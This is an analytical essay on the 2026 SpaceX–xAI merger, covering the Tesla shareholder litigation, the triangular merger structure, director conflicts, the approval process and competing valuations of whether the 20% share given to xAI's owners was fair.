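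The dispute over the chatbot is more evenly balanced. Tesla was developing AI for cars and robots in 2023, and the shareholders' lawyers stress that Musk himself called it an AI company. But a company that uses AI does not necessarily have a claim on every AI business its chief executive starts. Tesla's explanation for its 2026 investment could help either side. Tesla distinguished physical from digital AI, which suggests that xAI was in a different business, but it also claimed that the two fit together, which suggests that Tesla had an interest in xAI's work all along. If the shareholders are right, Tesla paid $2 billion for less than 1% of a business that Musk should have offered it at the beginning.

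No court has decided who is right. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) dismissed the suits on 13 April, along with a third about insider trading, because they were filed in the wrong state. In April 2024, Tesla had announced plans to move its legal home to Texas and adopt a bylaw sending derivative suits to the courts there. Shareholders approved both on 13 June, the day the Cleveland fund sued. The judge, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David, held that the bylaw applied even to suits filed before the vote, since Tesla had already announced the plan and the litigation had barely begun.

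In Bloomberg Government's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026), law professors disagreed about the ruling. Ann Lipton of the University of Colorado saw it as an attempt to "take the political heat off" Delaware, whose judges seldom give up cases that depend on the state's own law. Lawrence Hamermesh of Widener University thought Tesla had moved because Musk was angry about a ruling on his pay, not to escape these suits.

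The move may greatly affect the outcome. Tesla accepts that Delaware law still governs what happened before it left, including the founding of xAI. But Texas now lets companies restrict derivative suits to shareholders who own at least 3% of the stock, and Tesla has adopted such a rule. At the end of 2025, 3% of Tesla was worth about $45 billion, far more than the pension funds that sued could afford. Nobody yet knows whether a Texas court would apply the threshold to claims under Delaware law.

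On 13 May 2026, the shareholders asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). If they win, the suits would return to the Court of Chancery, where the defendants have other arguments for dismissal that David did not need to decide. One is that the shareholders should have asked Tesla's board to sue Musk before doing so themselves.

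## How the February 2026 merger was structured and approved

SpaceX and xAI signed their merger agreement on Saturday, 31 January 2026. They closed the deal and Musk announced it on Monday, 2 February. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) became public in May as an attachment to the S-1. It contains most of the details of how the deal worked and some about who approved it.

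### The terms

Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. The X merger had already turned each X share into 2.776 xAI shares, so someone who owned one X share before March 2025 ended up with about 0.4 of a SpaceX share. All xAI stock converted at the same ratio, so investors with preferred shares received ordinary SpaceX shares and lost any priority in repayment. Holders of xAI's high-vote stock received SpaceX shares with ten votes each. SpaceX cancelled the xAI shares it already owned.

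Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) gave two prices on the day, about $527 for a SpaceX share and $75.46 in cash for an xAI share. Both match the agreement, which prices a SpaceX share at $526.59, although only to calculate how many shares to withhold from employees for tax. Multiplying that price by the exchange ratio of 0.1433 gives $75.46. The agreement puts no total value on either company, but the reported $250 billion for xAI fits the share count. xAI had about 3.34 billion shares, counting employees' options and stock units and the shares that investors had agreed to buy but not yet received. At $75.46 each, they come to $252 billion. SpaceX split its shares five for one that May, which adjusts the SpaceX share price to $105.32 and the exchange ratio to 0.7165.

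All current and former employees, contractors and directors of xAI except Musk could take cash instead of SpaceX shares for any holdings that had vested. Reuters reported this option only for some xAI executives. Those eligible had until 27 February to decide. At SpaceX's listing price of $135, the shares were worth 28% more than the cash.

Whether 0.1433 was a fair ratio depends on what the two companies were worth, which is a separate question from how they structured and approved the deal.

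### Why xAI became a subsidiary

SpaceX used a triangular merger, in which the buyer merges a subsidiary, rather than itself, with the target. It set up two Nevada subsidiaries for the deal, on 21 January according to The D&O Diary. The first merged into xAI's parent company, X.AI Holdings Corp., whose shareholders received SpaceX shares. This left SpaceX as the only owner of X.AI Holdings Corp., which immediately merged into the second subsidiary, a limited liability company that took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

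The second step was mainly for tax reasons. When a merger counts as a tax-free reorganisation, the target's shareholders pay no tax on the shares they receive until they sell them. TaxProf Blog compared three structures that could qualify and judged the two-step merger the best fit, and the merger agreement relies on the same tax ruling. A plain share swap would have qualified only if SpaceX paid entirely in voting shares. A triangular merger that stopped after one step allows some cash, but SpaceX would have had to acquire at least 80% of xAI with voting shares, and xAI would have had to keep nearly all its assets. The two-step version counts as a direct merger, where up to 60% of the payment can be something other than shares, which was useful because nobody knew how many employees would take the cash.

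TaxProf Blog suggests that SpaceX could also save tax by using xAI's future losses to offset its own profits, and that this may have been one motive for the deal.

Lenders can often demand repayment when a borrower gets a new controller. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) reports that the merger's structure avoided this, according to people familiar with the deal. Matt Woodruff of CreditSights, a debt research firm, thought a traditional merger would probably have avoided it too, because xAI's debt contracts make an exception for Musk and his affiliates. The structure therefore removed a small risk of an expensive repayment.

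The same article claimed that the structure protects SpaceX from "any legal liability" for xAI. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer at Hughes Hubbard & Reed, told Reuters more cautiously that a target's earlier liabilities do not "necessarily" become the parent's. A parent company normally can't lose more than it has invested in a subsidiary. If X lost a lawsuit and couldn't pay, the winner could claim X's assets but not Starlink's satellites.

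This protection has gaps. SpaceX can give it up by contract, as it has for xAI's equipment leases from Valor, which SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees. Claimants can also sue SpaceX directly. In March 2026, the city of Baltimore sued SpaceX, X and xAI over sexualised images made with Grok. SpaceX says it will defend itself vigorously. Regulators sometimes penalise a subsidiary's owners too. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, its Irish company, xAI and Musk a total of €120 million for X's breaches of EU law, a decision they have challenged in court. SpaceX did not own X at the time, but a similar decision now could name it.

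SpaceX may also choose to pay xAI's debts when no court could force it to. Reuters reported that xAI's bonds traded at 107 cents on the dollar before news of the merger and at 113.5 cents two days after it closed. Bondholders apparently expected SpaceX to support xAI even though the two companies are legally separate. They were probably right, since SpaceX would be unlikely to let a company default just after paying $250 billion for it.

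### Tesla's stake and the antitrust filings

Tesla's $2 billion investment shows how the conversion worked. According to the S-1, Tesla owned 18,990,195 SpaceX shares after the split.

| | |
|---|---|
| Tesla's SpaceX shares after the split | 18,990,195 |
| The same holding before the split | 3,798,039 |
| xAI shares that convert into it at 0.1433 | about 26.5 million |
| Value at the merger price of $526.59 | $2.00 billion |
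| Value at the listing price of $135 (after the split) | $2.56 billion |

Tesla got SpaceX shares worth almost exactly what it had paid for its xAI shares. If it paid exactly $2 billion, each xAI share cost $75.46, the same as the merger price. Its stake in xAI, about 0.8% by the time of the merger, became about 0.15% of SpaceX. In its first-quarter report, Tesla (2026) valued the holding at $2,002 million as of 31 March. Under accounting rules, Tesla is presumed to have significant influence over SpaceX despite its small stake, because the two companies have the same chief executive.

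The timing is more awkward than the price. Tesla agreed to invest on 16 January. The Nevada subsidiaries were formed five days later, and Tesla disclosed the investment a week after that. Musk presumably knew by mid-January that a merger was possible. Tesla has not disclosed whether the directors who reviewed its investment also knew. They would have wanted to know, because Tesla was about to swap preferred shares in an AI company for ordinary shares in a rocket company. The swap turned out well for Tesla, at least up to the listing.

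Tesla had to wait for its SpaceX shares because US law requires anyone acquiring a large block of voting shares to first notify the antitrust authorities and observe a waiting period. The Federal Trade Commission's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) shows that the authorities cleared Tesla on 11 March. The review period ended the next day, and SpaceX then issued the shares. The merger itself probably needed no such notice, because the rules exempt deals between companies under the same control, which would help explain how it closed two days after signing.

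The notice also lists funds run by Valor and DFJ Growth on 11 March, and one run by Gigafund on 17 March, each time with Musk as the other party. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) took this to mean that Musk was selling some of his own holdings. More likely, the notice lists him because he controls SpaceX. The company's S-1 records that SpaceX itself issued the shares Tesla received. The clearances mean only that the authorities saw no reason to act on competition grounds. They do not address whether the merger was fair to any company's shareholders.

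The names of the funds matter more to the question of conflicts than the clearances do, because all three firms have a founder on SpaceX's board. The notice does not explain why the funds were acquiring SpaceX shares, but the most likely reason is that, like Tesla, they had owned xAI shares.

### Who sat on the two boards

xAI had only one director. The agreement refers to "the sole director of xAI" without a name, but it must have been Musk, because the S-1 states that he sat on xAI's board until the merger. He decided on behalf of xAI that the deal was fair to its shareholders, recommended it to them and signed it as president. xAI had nobody to put on a special committee.

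SpaceX's board was larger. The S-1 lists the directors as of May 2026 and when each of them joined.

| Director | Joined | Ties to Musk, xAI or Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2002 | Controller and sole director of xAI |
| Luke Nosek | 2008 | Co-founder of PayPal, as Musk is; co-founder of Gigafund |
| Gwynne Shotwell | 2009 | President of SpaceX; Musk has had the main say over her pay |
| Steve Jurvetson | 2009 | Tesla director from 2009 to 2020 |
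| Antonio Gracias | 2010 | Founder of Valor, which invested in xAI and leases equipment to it; Tesla director from 2007 to 2021 |
| Donald Harrison | 2015 | Executive at Google, which competes with xAI and owns SpaceX shares |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | February 2026 | Tesla director |
| Randy Glein | February 2026 | Co-founder of DFJ Growth; observer on SpaceX's board from 2009 |

Ehrenpreis and Glein joined too late to vote on an agreement signed in January, although Glein may have attended the discussions as an observer. The other six on the list were directors at the time, but the list would not include a director who left between January and May.

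For the listing, SpaceX's board classified Nosek, Jurvetson, Harrison, Ehrenpreis and Glein as independent under Nasdaq's rules. Those rules concern a director's general ties to the company, and a director can meet them and still have a stake in a particular deal. Of the six directors on the board in January, Musk, Shotwell and Gracias are not on the list. Nosek is, but his firm had probably invested in xAI.

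That leaves Jurvetson and Harrison. Neither the S-1's related-party section nor the antitrust notice shows an xAI stake for them or their firms, although a small stake might not appear in those documents. Jurvetson spent eleven years on Tesla's board with Musk. Harrison looks like the most independent of the six. As a SpaceX shareholder, his employer would have borne part of any overpayment, and it had no obvious reason to help a rival.

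A director with money in both companies does not necessarily gain by favouring the seller. Funds connected to Gracias owned 7.3% of SpaceX's Class A shares (which carry one vote each) as of May, worth about $53 billion at the merger price. If SpaceX overpaid, those funds lost on the SpaceX shares they already held and gained on any they received for xAI. Outsiders cannot tell which effect was larger, because the S-1's related-party section omits the number of SpaceX shares that Musk, Valor or the other directors' funds received in the merger.

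### How the two companies approved it

SpaceX's directors approved the agreement unanimously. SpaceX has not disclosed whether Musk took part in the decision, and a board may call a decision unanimous even when a conflicted director has abstained. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, signed for the company. Musk has had the main say over Johnsen's pay, so each signature came from Musk or from someone who worked for him.

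Harrison's vote is the best evidence that someone without a known interest in xAI considered the deal reasonable. It is fairly weak evidence, since he could not have stopped the deal. Musk could have outvoted him as a shareholder, and probably could have replaced him.

The merger also needed shareholder approval. At SpaceX this meant a majority of all votes, which Musk had. On 13 January the board had granted him a further 200 million restricted shares (a billion after the split) with ten votes each. Most of the conditions for keeping them are remote, including a Mars colony of a million people, but he can vote them in the meantime. He didn't need them for the merger because, going by the holdings in the S-1, he would have had roughly four-fifths of the votes without them.

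xAI needed a majority of all votes and a separate majority of the preferred shareholders' votes. The separate vote looks like a check on Musk, because most of xAI's outside investors held preferred shares. But 37% of the preferred shares belonged to Series A, which the agreement classes as high-vote stock. With two votes per share, Series A alone would have had a majority. The agreement does not name its owners, so it is unclear whether Musk could have won this vote too without any outside investor.

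Both approvals had to be in place before the closing, so the shareholders had at most a weekend after the signing to give them. Neither company could have held a normal shareholder meeting in that time. The agreement refers to xAI shareholders who had "not consented", which suggests that Musk and perhaps a few others approved the merger in writing. According to TaxProf Blog, the companies did not consult all their investors.

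xAI shareholders who had not consented could refuse the SpaceX shares and demand the fair value of their stock in cash under Nevada law. They had little to go on, because xAI was private and the notice explaining this right could arrive up to ten days after the merger. The agreement gave SpaceX's shareholders no equivalent right.

### What a listed company would have done

The D&O Diary cites Matt Levine's list of what would normally happen if two publicly traded Musk companies merged. The list is a useful standard for comparison.

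| Usual step | On record for the xAI merger | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Special committee | None in the agreement; impossible at xAI, which had one director | Whether some SpaceX directors met without Musk |
| Outside advisers | A separate law firm for each company | Whether a bank advised either company |
| Fairness opinion | None, according to TaxProf Blog | What the directors relied on instead |
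| Shareholder vote | A majority of all votes at each company, with Musk's included | How many other shareholders agreed |
| Full disclosure | The agreement, more than three months after the closing | How the parties arrived at 0.1433 |

The merger agreement doesn't mention a special committee or make a majority-of-the-minority vote a condition of closing. An agreement usually mentions a committee if the company had one, and includes the voting condition if the parties want it. The omissions are therefore strong evidence that there was no minority vote, and reasonable evidence that no committee had the power to refuse the deal. They don't rule out an informal discussion among the directors without a stake in xAI.

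SpaceX and xAI used separate law firms, an improvement on the X merger, when one firm acted for both companies and for Musk. *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) lists a large team for each side. Gibson Dunn advised SpaceX, and Sullivan & Cromwell advised xAI after what Bloomberg Law called a string of deals for Musk's companies. But both firms took instructions from companies that Musk controlled.

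The agreement doesn't look like the product of hard bargaining. A buyer usually makes the seller vouch for its accounts, taxes, contracts, patents and lawsuits, so that the buyer can withdraw or claim compensation if something turns out to be false. xAI vouched only for its legal existence, its share count and its authority to sign, and even those promises lapsed at closing. That is very little for a company with billions of dollars of debt and investigations under way in Europe.

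One innocent explanation is that companies with the same owner often use short contracts when they reorganise, and Musk already knew xAI's problems. Compensation would also have been pointless once SpaceX owned all of xAI, unless xAI's former shareholders had agreed to pay it. But an independent committee might have insisted that they agree, for example by holding back some of their SpaceX shares for a year.

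Merging before the listing made approval easier. SpaceX had no audit committee and no written policy for related-party transactions until it went public. The policy sends such deals to the audit committee and bars any member with an interest in the deal from taking part. The committee started with two members, Glein and Jurvetson. If they had reviewed the xAI merger, Glein would probably have had to step aside because of DFJ Growth, leaving Jurvetson to decide alone.

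A listed SpaceX would also have had to send its shareholders a detailed account of the merger before a vote. Musk would still have won the vote, so the listing rules alone would not have given the minority a veto. But shareholders would have known the terms in advance, and those who disliked them could have sold on the open market.

The D&O Diary's point that the listing only postponed scrutiny is true mainly for new investors, who could read about xAI in the S-1 before deciding whether to buy shares in the combined company at $135. Those who already owned SpaceX shares in January had no such choice, and they were the people a committee or a vote by minority shareholders would have protected.

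### The reply that investors chose this

Defenders can argue that SpaceX's investors knew what they were buying. Musk had run the company since 2002 and controlled its votes, and most of the large shareholders were professionals who could have asked for more protection or invested elsewhere. Levine made a similar argument about the X merger, writing in a passage quoted by Techdirt that "none of the shareholders of his private companies complain about anything he does". Justus Parmar, whose venture capital firm Fortuna Investments owns SpaceX shares, told Reuters that people were "very willing to buy in" to Musk's future and called his ability to execute world-class.

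Other investors were less sure. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) quoted a source saying that investors "mostly trust" Musk but would have been happier with "a clean SpaceX IPO". Even Parmar wondered how anyone could value such a conglomerate.

The argument works well for a venture fund that bought into several of Musk's companies because he ran them. It may reasonably prefer a controller who can merge two companies over a weekend to one who needs months of committee meetings. It may also have owned shares in both companies, in which case a wrong price would have cost it less.

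It works less well for SpaceX's employees, who received shares as part of their pay and may have owned no stake in xAI. xAI's staff could take cash at the merger price, while SpaceX's staff had to wait for one of the company's periodic buybacks. Anyone who invested before 2023 chose a rocket company before xAI existed. They accepted that Musk would make the decisions, including bad ones, but it is much less clear that they accepted his setting the price when SpaceX bought a company from him.

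## Whether the price was fair, and who gained or lost

SpaceX paid for xAI almost entirely in its own shares, so whether the price was fair depends on the value of both companies. If SpaceX had paid in cash, it would depend only on what xAI was worth.

### How the price divided the company

The deal valued SpaceX at $1,000 billion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). xAI's owners therefore received a fifth of the merged company:

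f = 250 / (1,000 + 250) = 20%

If SpaceX had been valued at $400 billion and xAI at $100 billion, SpaceX would have issued the same number of shares, leaving every owner with the same percentage of the combined company. In effect, SpaceX's owners gave up a fifth of their company and got four-fifths of xAI in return. The trade was even if SpaceX was worth four times as much as xAI.

Suppose the true values were S for SpaceX and X for xAI, and the merger itself neither created nor destroyed value. xAI's owners gave up a company worth X and received a fraction f of a company worth S + X. Their gain was

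f(S + X) − X

and SpaceX's owners lost the same amount. If SpaceX was worth $1,000 billion but xAI was worth only $125 billion, the merged company was worth $1,125 billion. xAI's owners got a fifth of that, or $225 billion, for something worth $125 billion. The transfer to them was $100 billion, and every SpaceX owner lost 10%. An employee with $500,000 of SpaceX shares would have lost $50,000.

| SpaceX's true value | xAI's true value | Gain or loss to xAI's owners |
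|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | $250 billion | 0 |
| $500 billion | $125 billion | 0 |
| $1,000 billion | $125 billion | +$100 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $400 billion | −$120 billion |

The formula ignores the small stake in xAI that SpaceX already owned, which would change these results only slightly.

SpaceX paid about $252 billion for xAI, based on the share count and share price in the merger agreement. Some accounts mistakenly give the price as $125 billion. That would make the merged company worth $1.125 trillion, but the company told its employees it was worth $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg.

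### What Musk stood to gain

According to NewsX, Forbes estimated that Musk owned 42% of SpaceX and 49% of xAI just before the merger. The SpaceX figure is fairly well supported, because Fortune gave almost the same percentage for his share of the merged company before the listing. The xAI figure has less support, and TaxProf Blog cites reports that he owned more than half of both companies.

His net gain is the transfer multiplied by the difference between his two stakes. With Forbes's estimates and a $100 billion transfer, it comes to

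$100 billion × (49% − 42%) = $7 billion

| | As owner of SpaceX | As owner of xAI | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (42% and 49%) | −$42 billion | +$49 billion | +$7 billion |
| SpaceX's other owners (58%) | −$58 billion | – | −$58 billion |
| xAI's other owners (51%) | – | +$51 billion | +$51 billion |

Musk therefore had only a weak financial motive to set xAI's price too high. Forbes valued his stakes in the two companies at about $458 billion, so even overpricing xAI by $100 billion would have made him less than 2% richer. Most of the money would have passed from SpaceX's other owners to xAI's other owners.

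The $7 billion is also sensitive to small errors because it depends on the gap between two estimates. If the 200 million restricted shares that SpaceX's board granted Musk in January counted, he would have owned about 48% of SpaceX and his gain would have almost vanished. *Elon Musk's SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports a 48.4% stake and notes that some of those shares were still subject to vesting. The restricted shares probably explain most of the difference between that figure and Forbes's. Since Musk may never earn them, 42% is the better measure of what he would have lost from an overpayment.

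NewsX also reported that the deal added $84 billion to Musk's fortune. That gain came from a higher valuation of SpaceX, not from overpricing xAI. Forbes raised its valuation of SpaceX from $800 billion before the merger to $1 trillion after it, and 42% of that increase is $84 billion. Its valuation of xAI stayed at $250 billion.

### Comparison with the last private prices

SpaceX's $800 billion valuation came from a tender offer in December 2025, in which existing shareholders could sell at a set price. xAI's Series E funding round in January 2026 valued it at $230 billion. At those prices, xAI's owners should have received 230 / 1,030, or 22.3%, of the merged company. They got 20%, a stake worth about $24 billion less. Musk would have lost about $1.7 billion.

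The real discount was probably larger. Tesla's Series E shares in xAI converted at about the price Tesla had paid, and Forbes valued xAI after its January fundraising at $250 billion, not $230 billion. The two figures may reflect the same share price, if the lower one leaves out employees' options and shares not yet issued. If so, the merger raised SpaceX's price by a quarter from December and left xAI's unchanged. xAI's owners would then have been due 23.8% of the combined company, and would have given up about $40 billion.

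This is good evidence against the charge that Musk inflated xAI's price at SpaceX's expense, if the earlier prices were about right. Neither came from an open market. In a tender offer, the company usually picks the price, and many sellers are employees with few other chances to sell. Morningstar's Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show SpaceX's valuation doubling from $400 billion to $800 billion at the end of 2025 in *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, and they doubt that its performance explains the later increases. But the December price could also have been too low. Investors paid much more six months later, although by then they were buying xAI too.

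xAI's January price is more likely to have been too high, because Tesla supplied some of the money and the new shares probably carried protections that ordinary shares lacked. With SpaceX at $800 billion, a fifth of the merged company was a fair price for an xAI worth $200 billion. That is only 13% below $230 billion, or 20% below $250 billion, and the protections alone might account for such a gap. The private prices therefore favour the deal, but not by a wide margin.

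### The case against xAI's price

When two companies merge by swapping shares, bankers often compare what each contributes with what its owners receive. xAI and X brought in 17% of the combined revenue for 2025, a little below the 20% of the combined company that their owners received. They also brought all of the operating losses. The AI business lost $6.4 billion that year, while the rest of SpaceX made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion.

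Slow growth is harder to excuse in a young company than losses, which are normal. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran, in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation*, finds that the AI business's revenue grew by about 22% in 2025, compared with almost 50% for Starlink. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, fell as competition and costs increased. He also estimates that the AI business invested more than $14 billion in equipment and research that year, over four times its revenue. However, these results include X, whose advertising sales hardly grew, so they may hide faster growth at Grok.

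Bloomberg's reporters were sceptical from the start. Bloomberg Law reported xAI's debts and scant revenue, along with regulators' growing scrutiny of Grok's sexualised images. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) called xAI's three years of competition with the leading AI developers "mixed", but suggested that SpaceX's help could make it a more dangerous rival. If xAI needed that help to compete, it was worth less on its own.

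Another complaint concerns staff departures from xAI around the time of the merger. SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions, told the US securities regulator in a letter that the departures should have prompted an analysis of whether xAI's assets had lost value, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. SOC owned no SpaceX shares. Its point is reasonable, since much of an AI developer's value lies in what its researchers know, but it matters less if most of xAI's value was in its data centres.

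### What SpaceX could gain from owning xAI

Defenders say that the two companies are worth more together than apart. Condon and O'Brien (2026) take their title, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, from Musk's own argument for the merger. Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* explains the argument more fully. A data centre on Earth may wait three to five years for a grid connection, and some places restrict its water use. Satellites could run on constant sunlight, and xAI would be a guaranteed first customer for the satellites until other companies became interested.

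The formula can include such benefits. If the merger creates extra value G, SpaceX's owners end up with 80% of S + X + G. If SpaceX was worth $1,000 billion and xAI $125 billion, they break even when G is $125 billion, as much as xAI itself was worth. SpaceX could therefore have overpaid for xAI and still left its shareholders better off, but only if the merger created more value than that.

SpaceX could have got some of these benefits without buying xAI, by launching computers into orbit for any AI company. A guaranteed customer is useful for testing a new service, but xAI would be paying largely with money from SpaceX. Even if the benefits are real, they depend heavily on Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing. An independent negotiator for SpaceX would have argued that xAI's owners should not get a fifth of the value SpaceX's rocket made possible.

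Access to capital justifies the merger better than the price. xAI needed huge sums, and SpaceX could supply them from Starlink's earnings and the roughly $86 billion raised in its listing. This helped xAI's owners more than SpaceX's. A company that needs money normally accepts a lower price, and the 20% split may already partly reflect that.

The defenders' best argument is probably xAI's control of computing power. Sacra reports that xAI built Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days and doubled the number of chips in another 92, and that such a project normally takes three to four years. Computing power was scarce, so xAI's ability to add it this quickly gave the company something to sell even if few people used its chatbot.

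### Results and computing contracts in 2026

The first results after the merger looked bad. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI business had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of about $2.5 billion.

Then SpaceX began renting its computers to xAI's competitors. On 6 May Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for the entire capacity of Colossus 1, the original Memphis site. On 5 June Google signed a similar contract for about 110,000 chips, which runs until 2029. Google pays a reduced rate through the end of September and $920 million a month after that.

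The AI business's revenue rose to $7.56 billion in the third quarter from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). It overtook Starlink, and SpaceX as a whole made its first operating profit since the listing. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, credits the growth to computing leases, Grok and the purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers. At the full rate, Anthropic alone would have paid $3.75 billion in the quarter, about half of the AI revenue.

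SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google both have 90-day termination clauses. At full rates they are worth $26 billion a year, but only about $6.5 billion is secure at any time. If a customer left, SpaceX would still have the chips and could rent them to someone else, so the main danger is a fall in the price of computing. That could happen quickly if AI developers built more data centres than they needed, and both customers would then have reason to leave or demand a discount. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that SpaceX needs customers outside the technology industry to support its spending. SpaceX's filing does not show how much it earns from such customers.

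The contracts are evidence in xAI's favour. Colossus existed before the merger, and in February few outsiders would have guessed from xAI's revenue that a competitor would soon pay $15 billion a year to use one site. Someone valuing xAI that month could have estimated what its chips would earn if rented out, and might have reached a much higher figure than one based on its chatbot.

But not all of the growth came from the business xAI's owners sold. After the merger, SpaceX bought Cursor with $60 billion of new shares, so all of SpaceX's shareholders paid for Cursor's revenue. They also paid for new equipment, on which the AI business spent $16.4 billion in the third quarter alone, more than twice its revenue.

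The rentals also changed the argument for the $250 billion price. Investors had valued xAI as a developer of advanced AI, but it then leased its original data centre to a rival that could apparently make more money from it. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies he considers overpriced, called renting out computing a commodity business that stock markets value much less highly. Whether he is right depends largely on how long computing stays scarce.

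### What outside analysts thought the companies were worth

Analysts published detailed valuations of SpaceX around the time of the listing. These are more useful if they value the AI business separately, because the merged company's total value cannot show how much of it each company's shareholders should have received.

A valuation by Owens and colleagues implies that xAI's owners deserved more than the 20% of the merged company they received. It put SpaceX at $63 a share, less than half the listing price and well below the merger's $105.32 (adjusted for the later stock split). Owens and colleagues valued rockets and Starlink at about $40 a share, or roughly $530 billion in total, compared with $1,000 billion in the merger. They valued the AI business at $203 billion. On those figures, xAI's owners deserved about 28% of the company. Charging all of the merged company's debt to xAI and crediting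 all of its cash to SpaceX lowers this to about 24%.

The $203 billion is an average of three very different scenarios. The table shows what each scenario would mean for the February split if all of the AI business's value belonged to xAI's former owners.

| Orbital data centres | Probability | Value of the AI business | Gain or loss to xAI's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed on a large scale | 7% | $1,370 billion | about −$990 billion |
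| Work, with limits | 50% | $284 billion | about −$120 billion |
| Fail | 43% | −$82 billion | about +$170 billion |
| Weighted average | | $203 billion | about −$56 billion |

The assumption behind the last column is very generous to xAI. The two successful scenarios depend on SpaceX's rockets. Without orbital data centres, the AI business has a negative value in this model, partly because SpaceX would have spent tens of billions of dollars trying to make them work. The 20% share was fair if xAI's owners contributed about $130 billion of the $203 billion, or roughly two-thirds. If they contributed half, SpaceX's owners overpaid by about $25 billion.

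AI revenue has since run ahead of the forecast. Owens and colleagues expected $15.7 billion for all of 2026, and almost half of that came in the third quarter alone. This might justify a higher value for the AI business, although they made their forecast before SpaceX decided to buy Cursor.

Damodaran was more optimistic about SpaceX as a whole. In *To Trillion(s) and Beyond*, he valued it at $1.22 trillion in April 2026, before the S-1 was public, and called AI the most uncertain of its three markets. In June he raised the AI revenue he expected in ten years from $80 billion to $160 billion, but cut the expected operating margin from 45% to 25%, so operating profit rose only from $36 billion to $40 billion. His valuation of the company hardly changed. Including the money from the listing, it was about $1.3 trillion, or $100 a share, slightly below the merger price.

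His assumptions imply that AI would eventually earn about 28% of the operating profit from SpaceX's three main businesses. AI's share of their value today must be lower, and could easily be near 20%, because AI needs far more investment to reach that profit. Like Morningstar's average, though, this is a value for the AI business as part of SpaceX, with SpaceX funding it.

Keith Snyder of the research firm CFRA told Fortune (2026) that AI made up 71% of SpaceX's valuation. He meant this as a criticism of the share price, and said he could get close to SpaceX's $2 trillion market value only by assuming "almost comical growth for AI". Taken literally, the 71% figure would mean that xAI's owners sold far too cheaply.

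None of these valuations shows that the 4-to-1 ratio was clearly wrong. The ratio looks defensible if xAI's owners deserve credit for most of the AI business's later value, and too generous to them if that value came mostly from SpaceX's rockets, cash and reputation. An independent committee would have had to bargain over how much credit each side deserved.

### Why the later share price does not settle it

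SpaceX's shares have mostly traded well above the merger price. The earlier prices in the table are adjusted for the stock split, and the December 2025 figure assumes the number of shares stayed about the same until February.

| Date | Price per share | Compared with the merger price |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (tender offer) | about $84 | −20% |
| 2 February 2026 (xAI merger) | $105.32 | – |
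| 11 June (listing price) | $135 | +28% |
| 12 June (first day's close) | $161 | +53% |
| 16 June | $201.68 | +91% |
| 23 September | $148.36 | +41% |
| 23 October | $147.49 | +40% |
| 27 November | $127.44 | +21% |
| 4 December | about $132 | +25% |

SpaceX's share price has swung widely since the listing. It rose to almost 50% above the listing price in three trading days, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX rally continues, expanding sky-high valuations*. By late July it had fallen to about half its June peak. After the third-quarter results, it gained 7.79% one day and lost 9.14% the next, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Fall 0.59% Over Monthlong Period Through Oct. 23* (2026). EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) recorded a further decline into late November. The December price, calculated from EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain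 to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026), is slightly below the listing price.

People who owned SpaceX shares before the merger have made money since February, at least on paper. That does not mean they got a fair price for the fifth of the company they gave up. Former owners of SpaceX and xAI now hold the same shares, and the share price cannot show how much of the company's value came from each side.

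Suppose SpaceX was worth $1,000 billion in February and xAI only $125 billion, and both then grew by 50%. SpaceX's original owners would now hold shares worth $1,350 billion, a gain of 35%. Without the merger they would have had $1,500 billion, so the rise in the share price would have hidden a loss of $150 billion.

The later prices also reflect things that nobody knew in February, including the Anthropic and Google contracts. A fair price is one that made sense on the information available at the time, so the later prices do not prove that the February price was fair. The same standard would apply in Musk's favor if the market for AI computing collapsed in 2027, since the collapse would not prove that the February price was unfair.

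The listing price is even weaker evidence. Only about 5% of SpaceX's shares were on sale, and funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index had to buy some soon afterwards, which can keep a price high for a while. Owens and colleagues predicted that the shares might rise at first for these reasons, even though they valued the shares at less than half the price.

Neither SpaceX's nor xAI's shares traded on a stock market in February 2026, so the most useful evidence, how each company's share price reacted to the announcement, doesn't exist. A fall in SpaceX's shares and a rise in xAI's would have suggested that investors thought SpaceX was paying too much. The study of South Korea's chaebols used this approach.

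## What SpaceX took onto its books, and what it disclosed

Accounting rules normally require a company that buys another to value everything it acquires, and its auditor checks the valuation. Different rules apply when the same person controls both companies, as Musk did with SpaceX and xAI, so SpaceX's shareholders never got this second opinion on the price of xAI.

### Combining the companies at their old values

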